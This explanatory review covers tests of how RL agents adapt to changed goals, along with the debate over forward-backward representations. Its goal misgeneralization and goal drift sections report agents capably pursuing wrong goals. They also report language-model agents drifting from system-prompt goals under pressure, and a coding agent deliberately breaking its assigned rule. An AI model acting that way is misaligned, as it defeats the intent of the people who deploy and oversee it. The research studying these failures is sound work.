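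The reply is more convincing for failures than for successes. If DreamerV2 cannot adapt to one changed reward in a world with two targets, there is little reason to expect it to do better in a world with hundreds. The test also helped researchers find out why it fails. Passing the test is weaker evidence, particularly for methods designed with LoCA in mind.

A pass also doesn't prove that an agent plans with a model of individual steps. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* warns that a simple task can be solved in many ways, so behaviour alone reveals little about the mechanism. In the corridor, for example, suppose an agent has stored successor features for "always go left" and "always go right". Once it learns that cell 5 gives a reward of 1, it values going left from cell 3 at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and going right at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. It therefore turns left and passes,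 although it has no record of which cell follows which. LoCA2 would not expose this agent either, because a slippery floor around T1 doesn't alter the best route from anywhere else. A tester would have to change the routes themselves to expose it, as Momennejad and colleagues did with their sequences of pictures.

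## Tests that separate what an agent can do from what it pursues

An agent that scores badly after a change may have lost its ability to act, or it may still be capable but pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose the reward in the corridor moves to the left end. One agent shuttles between cells 3 and 4 until time runs out, and another walks straight to the right end. Both score 0, although only the second has kept its skill.

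AI safety researchers care about this difference because skill can make a wrong goal more harmful. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. They call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, and a *capability generalization failure* when it no longer does anything sensible.

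In the standard tests for goal misgeneralization, the tester keeps the reward function the same but changes the setting, so that two goals that required the same behaviour in training now require different behaviour. The tester then records which goal the agent pursues.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the far left of each level and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. Only the coin gives a reward.

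Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels of this kind for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents generally ignored it and carried on competently to the end of the level. To separate the two kinds of failure, the researchers counted two outcomes:

- In a *failure of capability*, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. They counted these on levels with the coin in its usual place.
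- In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent misses the coin but reaches the end. They counted these on levels with randomly placed coins.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, goal misgeneralization became much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that did not seek the coin got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

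It can also be hard to say what the agent is pursuing instead. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the behaviour in CoinRun, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. Yet its value network, which estimates future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. A tester who inferred the agent's goal from its value estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

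### Keys, chests and two definitions

In another of their environments, Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Training mazes have twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes have twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the trained agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. It had apparently learned to value keys, which are only a means to the reward, more than the reward itself.

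Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions: the agent earns little reward in the new setting, and

p_agent(path) > p_device(path)

Here p_agent is the probability of the agent's path, averaged over many goals it might be pursuing, and p_device is the probability averaged over many fixed rules that have no goal. They tested the method on artificial paths in a 20 × 20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path came from a goal-directed agent when the path led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when the path was random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the CoinRun results rely on counting outcomes.

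In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, while its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. "Capable" means that someone could tune the agent to do the task quickly, compared with training it from scratch. Their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

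Shah and colleagues' main example is an agent that must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. In training, it learned to follow an expert bot that visited them correctly. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still navigated well but followed the bot, even though it could observe its negative rewards. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the trained agent's competence made its score worse.

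### Asking a mentor for help

One possible remedy is to let the agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Their mentor was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins, and it chose the action whenever the first agent asked. They used 1,000 levels to test each way of deciding when to ask.

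An agent that asked a mentor for help whenever it was unsure of its next action always did better than one with no help. But it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking when an anomaly detector flagged the scene as unusual worked better. Asking at random moments clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty and roughly matched the anomaly detector, probably because the mentor stepped in earlier in the level.

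To find out why the agent did not ask for help when it saw the coin, Trinh and colleagues trained a selector on the test levels to decide when to call the mentor. Given the game image, the selector called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. Given the agent's internal state instead, it called 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it tended to call near ledges. This suggests that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin.

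If so, CoinRun is a less clear case of intact ability than it first appears. The agent can still run and jump, but it would have to learn to recognise the coin before pursuing it. Whether it meets Shah and colleagues' added condition depends on how quickly further training could teach it to pursue the coin.

### Training on adversarially chosen levels

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) change the training instead. They observe that pursuing a wrong goal may barely reduce an agent's average return. Suppose a mouse must find cheese in a maze, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training levels. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average return may produce that policy.

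Their remedy uses *regret*:

regret on a level = best possible return − the agent's return

An adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary will favour levels with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. This assumes the policy observes the whole level.

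When training levels were sampled at random, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of them had the cheese elsewhere. With adversarial selection, 1% was enough to stop this. Random sampling also required about 10% in a version of Keys and Chests, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

The strongest adversary prevented the failure in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But it used the exact best possible return, which is rarely available in practice. When it had to estimate that return from the agent's past scores, it did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests, where agents seldom earn a high score by chance. An adversary that can only replay levels drawn from the training set also cannot help if none of those levels distinguishes the goals.

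### Old goals after retraining

Further training on a new goal does not necessarily remove an old one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 12 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. Finally, they put every agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

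Training had not determined most of these choices, but they were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on the second. They also valued the new shape less when the two goals shared a feature, such as being red. An agent can therefore do well on a target task after fine-tuning and still favour its old goal when both objects are present, which its score on the target task would not reveal.

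### Language-model agents with a switched goal

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in a *system prompt*, a text that sets out its role. *Goal drift* means its behaviour moves away from that goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this in a simulated investment fund, where the agent had to either maximise profit or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited only one of the two goals.

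In the pressure test, the goal stayed the same for 30 trading quarters while emails and news articles argued for the other goal. In the switching test, the agent first had to pursue profit, then return to cutting emissions once the fund had met a set target. Drift in purchases was

drift = share of budget spent on goal-aligned stocks without pressure or switching − the same share in the test

with negative results counted as 0. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, drift was 0.2. A separate score measured failure to sell stocks left over from the profit phase.

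Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in any of 240 switching runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini's drifted substantially after 16 quarters. All four models tested were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones. When Arike and colleagues asked the agents to name their goal after a switch under pressure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong one, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs. This check is useful because an agent that names the right goal but keeps the wrong stocks may be failing to carry out its aim rather than pursuing a different one.

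Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with newer models and added harder tests in *Inherited Goal Drift*. They based the drift score on the agent's current holdings, so an agent could recover from earlier drift. If it had invested all its money, the score was the share of its holdings in stocks that opposed its goal.

| Test | What the agent faces | Models that kept to the current goal |
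|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Emails and news against its goal | All except GPT-4o mini |
| Pressure after a takeover | A record of GPT-4o mini drifting for 30 steps | Consistently, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini |
| Switch after a takeover | A record of GPT-4o mini handling a 32-step first phase and the switch | Consistently, only GPT-5.1 |
| Reversal | Its own record of pursuing profit, with the system prompt rewritten to ask for low emissions | GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning |

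The reversal test comes closest to changing only the reward. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed it, even though the new goal was in the prompt. Both had resisted ordinary pressure, so an agent that keeps to one fixed goal won't necessarily follow a new one, and the first is poor evidence of the second. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones. Results also varied with the setting, and most models recovered better after a takeover when the task was to order a queue of hospital patients.

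Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini often kept old stocks until Menon and colleagues said explicitly that the budget included existing holdings. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with coding agents given a rule to follow. When the rule favoured speed but comments in the code urged security, GPT-5 mini's violations rose to 100% by the ninth of 12 tasks, and a second model judged them deliberate. In a test without such comments, GPT-5 mini also broke its rule increasingly often, but the judge did not find that it had planned to, so those violations may have been lapses in ability.

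### When the user changes the goal

Tests with simulated customers measure adaptation separately from success. In *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), customers change their request partway through a conversation. An agent "recovers" if it acknowledges the new request and does not hand the customer to a human. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%. But Claude had the higher task score, 69.9% to 59.5%, so noticing a new goal is evidently a different skill from achieving it.

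In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user does not fully announce the change of goal, which makes it harder to notice. The paper's *staleness* score counts failures in which the agent's result still fits the user's old goal. On online shopping tasks, it ranged from about 4% to 10% across methods, while the agents failed 42–54% of all tasks, so most failures had some other cause. The method with the lowest staleness also had the lowest success rate, so a low score is not enough to show that an agent adapts well.

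Researchers have no agreed measure of goal drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes existing proposals as early and non-standardized, and notes that drift is still hard to distinguish from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence.

### Did the training ever specify the goal?

A common objection is that the agent in CoinRun made no mistake. If the coin is always at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward, and only the designer knows which was intended. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their CoinRun and maze tasks leave the goal underspecified. In one maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a failure only if the designer cared about shape.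 The choice could not have been predicted from a general rule, since shape usually mattered more than colour to Brown and Young's agents.

The main reply is that the failure also occurs when training does distinguish the goals. In Shah and colleagues' grid world, the agent earns rewards for apples and loses reward when monsters catch it. Shields protect it but earn nothing. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. Its training had rewarded apples but not shields, so it had the information it needed to tell the two goals apart. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem. Similarly, the mouse went to the corner even after training in which a few per cent of levels had the cheese elsewhere.

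The objection is right that the agent should not be blamed when the training data fit both goals equally well. But designers can rarely foresee every pair of goals that their training fails to separate, and they can use the test to find out which one their agent pursues.

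## Disagreement over whether one agent can serve every new reward

In 2021, Touati and Ollivier proved that an agent with an exact forward-backward (FB) representation has the best policy for every reward function in its environment. Some researchers see this as a realistic way to build a single pretrained agent that can take on any new goal. Others reply that no agent of practical size can have an exact representation, so any such agent will serve only the rewards that its features and training data cover. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) makes the most detailed case for the second view.

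Both sides agree on most of the mathematics. Touati and colleagues had already acknowledged that an FB agent with a finite number of features is exactly optimal only for a limited family of rewards. The two sides disagree about how much this matters in practice.

### Why exact FB needs so many numbers

FB has to reproduce a table of discounted future visits for each of its policies. Zheng and colleagues use a table with one row and one column for every state-action pair, meaning a state together with an action the agent can take there. If there are n pairs, FB must build an n × n table by multiplying F, which has d numbers for each row, by B, which has d numbers for each column. Their argument runs as follows:

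1. Apart from a constant factor, the table is the inverse of the matrix I − γP, where I is the identity matrix and P contains the probabilities of going from each pair to each other pair in one step. This inverse always exists when γ is below 1, so no row of the table is a combination of other rows. The table therefore has rank n.
2. The product of F and B has a rank of at most d, so it can match the table only if d is at least n.
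3. If d is smaller than n, B compresses n rewards into fewer than n numbers. Some reward function that is not zero everywhere must then give a task vector of zeros, and the agent will predict a value of 0 for every action.
4. Multiplying that reward function by a constant multiplies the true values but leaves the predictions at 0. The error can therefore be as large as one likes.

A robot whose joints can take any angle has infinitely many state-action pairs, so no finite d is enough.

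In the corridor, rewards depend only on the cell the agent enters, so five numbers are enough, one for each cell. Suppose B has only four, because cells 2 and 4 share one:

| Cell | B |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Now suppose that entering cell 2 earns 1 and entering cell 4 costs 1. If the data contain both cells equally often, their contributions to the task vector cancel, leaving (0, 0, 0, 0), and the agent rates left and right equally. The best policy from cell 3 is to step into cell 2 and back forever, which is worth 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26. If the rewards were 1,000 and −1,000, the agent would still predict 0, and its error would be about 5,263. Another choice of four numbers could handle this reward but would fail on a different one.

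The phrase "arbitrarily large" makes the problem sound worse than it is, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 does not change which policy is best or what share of the possible reward the agent misses. The problem is that the agent cannot tell left from right, whatever the size of the rewards.

### Are real tasks arbitrary?

The proof shows that the agent fails on some rewards, but these may not be rewards anyone would want to use. In a large environment, such a reward might be positive for one angle of a robot's knee and negative for a nearly identical one. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, point out that the tasks in common benchmarks are far from arbitrary. These tasks involve walking, jumping and other behaviour that the body can physically produce.

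A few features can also cover many useful goals. According to Touati and colleagues, an agent needs only four features to reach any position on a two-dimensional grid, even one with 10,000 positions. They also argue that a model of which states an agent visits over the long run should compress better than a model of single steps. A physical system changes little in one step, so a single-step model has to keep nearly every state distinct. Over many steps, the exact starting point usually matters less, so fewer numbers can describe where the agent is likely to go.

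This reply works well for broad goals such as running forwards, but less well for goals that depend on a detail. A delivery robot may need to treat two almost identical doors in opposite ways, and an agent whose features do not distinguish the doors would fail just as the agent in the corridor does. Benchmarks that test only walking and running would not reveal this failure.

### A target that moves during training

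Zheng and colleagues raise a second objection, which applies even when d is large enough. F determines the agent's policies, and those policies determine the visits that F should predict, so each change to F also changes what it should predict. When an agent learns the values of one fixed policy, each full round of updates shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, which guarantees that the values converge. Zheng and colleagues prove that FB's updates are not guaranteed to shrink the error this way, but they leave open whether FB converges.

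They then trained FB in an environment with three states and three actions, using nine numbers so that the rank condition held. After 100,000 updates, it still had not reached an exact solution. Adding a constant to every reward should raise all the values equally, but FB's predictions did not quite do this. Changing the learning rate did not fix the problem, which also appeared in a second environment with five states. However, the errors were small and the agent's policies were close to the best ones, so the experiment is good evidence that FB converges imperfectly but weak evidence that this makes it behave badly.

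### One-step FB

Zheng and colleagues propose a simpler method, *one-step FB*, which predicts visits only for the policy that produced the data. F no longer takes a task vector as input, and each update uses the next recorded action instead of the one the agent would choose. Given a new reward, the agent calculates the task vector z as before and takes the action with the highest F(s, a) · z. In effect, it chooses the action that would be best if it then followed the policy that produced the data.

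Suppose the data in the corridor come from an agent that moves at random, and the reward is at the right end. From cell 3, going right and then moving at random is worth about 0.60, while going left first is worth about 0.15. Both values are lower than under the best policy, but going right still has the higher value, so the agent goes right. If the data instead come from an agent that always goes right and the reward moves to the left end, both actions in cell 3 have a value of 0, and the method fails.

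Because the data never change, one-step FB has a fixed target. Its errors in the three-state environment fell to 10⁻⁷ or less, but its target was also easier than FB's, so the comparison is uneven. One-step FB lacks the guarantee that started the dispute. Even with unlimited dimensions, it may miss the best policy, because one step of improvement is sometimes not enough.

### Tests on 46 tasks

Zheng and colleagues compared one-step FB with FB and five other methods on 16 ExORL tasks and 30 OGBench tasks. Each method trained without rewards and then received 100,000 recorded transitions labelled with the new reward. The table shows FB, one-step FB and three of the other methods. ICVF learns features from the values of states for many possible goals, and HILP learns features in which the distance between two states reflects how many steps apart they are. The first four rows give average returns,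 out of 1,000 for the first three rows and 250 for the arm. The remaining rows give success rates in per cent.

| Environment | Laplacian | ICVF | HILP | FB | One-step FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 228 | 619 | 393 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 125 | 187 | 116 | 271 | 378 |
| Four-legged robot | 462 | 546 | 352 | 246 | 645 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 3 | 23 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| AntMaze, large | 9 | 23 | 34 | 25 | 30 |
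| AntMaze, teleport | 3 | 29 | 19 | 16 | 11 |
| Cube, one block | 6 | 13 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Scene | 4 | 8 | 19 | 6 | 8 |
| Cube, from images | – | – | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Scene, from images | – | – | 4 | 13 | 16 |

One-step FB beat FB in eight of the ten environments. Zheng and colleagues give its average advantage as 24% in their abstract, but as a factor of 1.4 beside their results. The ten ratios in their table average about 1.43, which matches the second figure. Much of that advantage comes from the four-legged robot and the arm, and without those two it is about 18%. The arm still failed at nearly everything, although its score more than doubled, from 10 to 22 out of 250.

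The results do not suggest that any of these agents can serve every reward. ICVF had by far the highest score on the walker but scored half as much as one-step FB on the cheetah. On the OGBench tasks with exact measurements, no method averaged above 34%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that one-step FB does poorly there because a reward for reaching a single goal gives it little information for calculating the task vector.

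The rank argument does not explain the difference between FB and one-step FB, because both used 50 dimensions for ExORL and 128 for OGBench. When Zheng and colleagues varied this number between 25 and 512 for one-step FB, more dimensions did not consistently help. Something other than the rank limit seems to be limiting the scores at these sizes.

### Why FB came first in 2023

FB had the best overall score in the earlier tests by Touati and colleagues, and features from the Laplacian method came second. The two studies differ in several ways.

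| | Touati and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data for ExORL tasks | From three exploration methods | From one of the three, RND |
| Labelled examples of the reward | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Tuning | The same settings for every method | Separate settings for each method and environment |
| Rivals | Ten kinds of features, not including ICVF or HILP | Five methods, including ICVF and HILP |
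| Score | Share of a top-line | Return or success rate |

Stronger competing methods explain why FB no longer leads on the walker, but not why the Laplacian method now does poorly there. In the tests by Touati and colleagues, the Laplacian method was among those that did well on the walker, and results were broadly consistent across datasets. In the 2026 tests it averaged only 228 on the walker, although ICVF's 619 shows that the data allow much higher scores. More labelled examples and separate tuning should have helped the Laplacian method, so its low score most likely comes from a difference in how the researchers implemented or trained it. Zheng and colleagues wrote all the methods from scratch because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on these benchmarks.

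FB's first place therefore held only for the methods and settings of that study, and the new ranking may also change with other methods or settings. The 2026 results have no top-line, so it is unclear whether ICVF's 619 on the walker is close to the best that the data allow or well below it.

### Actions missing from the data

An agent may also fail because its training data cover too little, regardless of how many dimensions it has. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) trained FB on small datasets with little variety, which they consider typical of records from real systems. As the datasets became smaller and lower in quality, FB predicted higher values even though its actual returns were low.

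Offline learners tend to overestimate the value of actions that are missing from their data. FB does this for every task vector because each update uses the action with the highest estimated value under the current policy, even if the data do not contain that action.

In one experiment, Jeen and colleagues removed every leftward action from a maze dataset. The remaining data were still enough to reach two test goals, but FB reached neither. A modified version, VC-FB, reached both. For all task vectors, it adds a penalty that lowers the value of actions the agent favours and raises the value of recorded ones. Another version, MC-FB, lowers the predicted visits instead of the values. In tests with only 100,000 transitions per dataset, both versions did better overall than plain FB, and they did no worse on large, varied datasets.

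Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that such penalties only partly solve the problem. A predicted number of visits cannot sensibly be negative, yet FB and MC-FB both produced many negative predictions on the walker, along with others that were far too large. Their method, BREEZE, changes two parts of the training:

- When it updates F, it uses the value of good recorded actions from the next state, not the value of whatever action the policy would choose.
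- It trains the policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those that seem better than average for the task.

BREEZE also uses a more flexible kind of policy. Its predictions were mostly in a plausible range, and it scored best or close to best on ExORL and a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Making FB's original networks larger brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come from size alone.

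These corrections make an agent more reliable by keeping it close to the behaviour in its data. They cannot help with a reward that requires behaviour missing from the data, so the sceptics are right on this point. But an agent trained on the same data for that reward alone would have the same problem, so the limit comes from the data rather than from using one agent for many rewards.

### Practising on plausible rewards

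During training, FB and similar methods usually practise on task vectors drawn at random from all directions. Bendib and colleagues argue that most of this practice is wasted. A policy's return is the dot product of its successor features and the task vector z. A body can produce only certain combinations of features, and in a space with many dimensions a random z is nearly at right angles to most of them. All policies then earn almost the same return, and the agent cannot learn which is better. For random task vectors of length 1, Bendib and colleagues show that

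average variance of return between policies = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / d

where the λs measure how much the policies' feature sums vary in each direction. If the total variation stays the same while d rises from 50 to 1,000, this variance falls to a twentieth, and the typical difference in return between policies falls to a little over a fifth. This may help explain why adding dimensions, which the rank argument seems to recommend, does not reliably improve scores.

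Their remedy is to derive training tasks from recorded behaviour. They select a stretch of a recorded path, add up the discounted features along it and scale the sum to length 1. This gives a task vector that points towards something the body has done. They then fit a statistical model to many such vectors and draw the training tasks from it.

On the walker, the cheetah and the four-legged robot, this raised scores by 20% on average and did better in 13 of 15 comparisons. It improved FB on all three. With random task vectors, scores on the walker and cheetah fell almost to failure at 750 and 1,000 dimensions, while the new method's scores stayed much higher. Mixing random tasks back in generally made performance worse.

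These results support the reply that useful rewards are far from arbitrary. They also suggest that an agent serves plausible rewards better when it prepares only for those. Bendib and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent may do worse on behaviour that is possible but rare in the data. The benchmark tasks are too ordinary to measure this.

### Objectives that no reward can express

Even an exact FB agent would have a further limit, because some objectives do not correspond to any reward function. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, give an example with one state and two actions, in which the aim is to use both actions equally often. Suppose the agent takes the first action with probability p, and the actions earn r₁ and r₂. Its average reward is

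p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂

If r₁ and r₂ differ, the agent does best by always taking the action with the higher reward. If they are equal, every p is equally good, so no choice of rewards makes p = 0.5 the only best answer. The same problem arises when an agent should explore evenly or imitate someone whose behaviour varies, because these objectives depend on the whole pattern of visits, whereas a reward function scores each visit separately.

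Plain FB tends to learn policies that always take the same action in a given state, so it may not learn a good policy for such an objective. *Soft FB* adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour during training. The length of the task vector controls the strength of the bonus. A vector of zeros gives random behaviour, while one with a length close to 1 makes the agent almost always take the same action in a given state. For a new objective, the agent tries many task vectors, estimates the visits each would produce and keeps the one that scores best.

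Bagatella and colleagues first tested this in a simple environment where the agent picks a point on a plane with its first action and then stays there. Both methods in the table used an additional model to estimate visits.

| Objective | FB | Soft FB |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise an ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Imitate an agent with varied behaviour | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Explore as evenly as possible | 0.37 | 0.90 |
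| Maximise reward within a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Perform well under uncertain rewards | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Each score is an average of only three runs, and the score of 0.65 has a margin of error of 0.52, so it suggests little more than that success is possible. The result for exploration is much clearer. On larger simulated bodies, soft FB also explored more evenly than FB, and it matched or beat FB on ordinary rewards when the bonus was small.

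In theory, soft FB contains a nearly optimal policy for any objective that varies smoothly with the pattern of visits. But this again assumes an exact representation, which would need infinitely many dimensions in a continuous environment. Soft FB lets an agent accept more kinds of goals but does not remove the rank limit.

### What result would settle the dispute

Experiments cannot overturn the rank argument, but they could help show how often people will want the rewards that an agent handles badly, which no proof can establish. A decisive test would need rewards from people who had not seen the agent's features or data, including rewards that depend on small details. For each reward, the tester would measure how accurately the features can express it, then compare the pretrained agent with two agents trained only for that reward, one using the same data and one collecting its own.

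If the pretrained agent performed nearly as well as the first specialist even on the rewards its features represented least accurately, the rank limit would matter little in practice. If it fell further behind as the features became less accurate, and adding dimensions closed the gap after training on suitable tasks, the sceptics would be right that the representation limits the agent. A large gap between the two specialists would instead suggest that the data is the problem. Existing studies include parts of this test, but they mostly use the same few bodies and a short list of familiar movements.

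## Disagreement over how much computation and feedback a test should allow

Researchers disagree about whether a test should allow a pretrained agent extra computation or practice on a new reward. The agent may score badly because it chose the wrong policy, even if it has already learned a better one. A second of extra computation or a few practice episodes could then raise its score considerably.

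Di Ventura and colleagues allow no fine-tuning, planning or substantial computation after the agent receives the reward. In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues instead expect pretraining to supply a reasonable first policy that the agent can then improve. If people will use these agents this way, a test that bars all practice is stricter than necessary.

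Even a strict test often gives the agent thousands of states labelled with rewards. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) points out that nobody can prepare such a list in advance if the reward comes from a user's reactions.

### Where zero-shot ends

"Substantial computation" is vague, so Di Ventura and colleagues propose a reference point called *instant extraction*. A method qualifies if the computation needed to find a policy for a new reward does not grow with the number of policies the agent has stored. An FB agent qualifies because it calculates one task vector however many policies it holds, but an agent that uses generalized policy improvement does not, because it has to evaluate every stored policy.

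Di Ventura and colleagues treat instant extraction as the strictest form of zero-shot transfer but do not say where zero-shot ends. They are fairly lenient towards a search through stored policies because it is quick and only selects behaviour the agent already has, whereas a planner creates new behaviour. This distinction is not always clear, because selecting among stored policies can also produce new behaviour. When both ends of the corridor carried a penalty, generalized policy improvement kept the agent in the middle forever, which neither stored policy would do.

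The criterion also measures how computation time grows, although someone waiting for a robot to start work would care more about the total time. A method that always took an hour would meet the criterion, while one that checked ten policies in a millisecond would not.

### Why least squares can choose the wrong policy

Most of these agents find the task vector by *ordinary least squares* (OLS), which picks the vector z that minimizes the average squared error of the predicted rewards, φ(s) · z, over the labelled states. FB's rule amounts to the same calculation with rescaled features. This calculation can go wrong when the states with the highest rewards are rare in the data.

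Suppose the agent in the corridor describes each cell by a single feature, which is −1 for cell 2, 1 for cell 5 and 0 for the others. Entering cell 2 earns 1 and entering cell 5 earns 10. From cell 3, walking to cell 5 is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while stepping in and out of cell 2 forever is worth about 5.26. But of 100 labelled records, 90 are of cell 2 and only four are of cell 5. Least squares gives

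z = (90 × (−1) × 1 + 4 × 1 × 10) / (90 + 4) = −50 / 94, or about −0.53

The agent therefore predicts a reward of 0.53 in cell 2 and −0.53 in cell 5, so it steps in and out of cell 2. If the records had covered the two cells equally, z would have been 4.5 and the agent would have walked right, which is the better policy and one it already had.

### Correcting the choice in about a second

In October 2026, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, introduced BLS, which adjusts the task vector without any new experience. They prove that when an agent follows the best policy for its predicted reward,

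loss ≤ difference in visits × largest error in the predicted reward

The first factor measures how much the states this policy visits differ from those the truly best policy visits. If either factor is zero, the loss is zero, so an agent can predict rewards badly and still behave perfectly. Least squares minimizes only the errors in predicted reward.

BLS cannot calculate the difference in visits, because it does not know the best policy. It relies on two rules of thumb: good policies tend to visit high-reward states often, and rewards that rank states in the same order tend to produce similar behaviour. It works as follows:

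1. It calculates the least-squares vector.
2. It divides the labelled states into a high-reward group, G, and the rest, N. On OGBench, G contains the states with the maximum reward. For rewards that vary more gradually, it contains the top 5%.
3. It takes 500 gradient steps to reduce

log Σ_G e^(−φ(s) · z) + log Σ_N e^(φ(s) · z) + λ × (average squared change in predicted reward)

The first term penalises low predictions in G, and the second penalises high predictions in N. The third keeps the predictions close to those from least squares. In the corridor, with cell 5 as G and without the full method's rescaling, setting λ = 1 moves z from −0.53 to about 0.48, and the agent walks right. With λ = 10, z reaches only −0.43, and the agent still makes the wrong choice.

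On OGBench, BLS raised the average success rate for all five feature-learning methods that Tu and colleagues tested. TD-JEPA, a recent method, learns features by predicting what the agent will encounter in the long run. The table gives averages over nine datasets, in per cent.

| Features | OLS, exact measurements | BLS, exact measurements | OLS, images | BLS, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0 | 18.0 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
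| ICVF | 25.8 | 28.3 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| HILP | 31.1 | 39.1 | 33.4 | 39.4 |
| FB | 40.8 | 44.8 | 37.5 | 39.1 |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6 | 45.3 | 35.7 | 39.8 |

Some individual scores fell. With FB in the large AntMaze, success rose from 52.4% to 63.5% on navigate data but dropped from 51.5% to 45.7% on stitch data.

BLS also improved 18 of 20 control tasks, averaged over four kinds of features, and 42 of the 45 reward tasks in HumEnv. However, the HumEnv comparison with OLS overstates the gain, because FB-CPR normally uses a weighted rule that already gives high-reward states more influence. Averaged over five trained agents, OLS reached 50% of expert performance, the weighted rule 61% and BLS 65%, so the simpler weighted rule provided much of the gain over OLS. BLS reached 70% when it started from the weighted rule instead of OLS.

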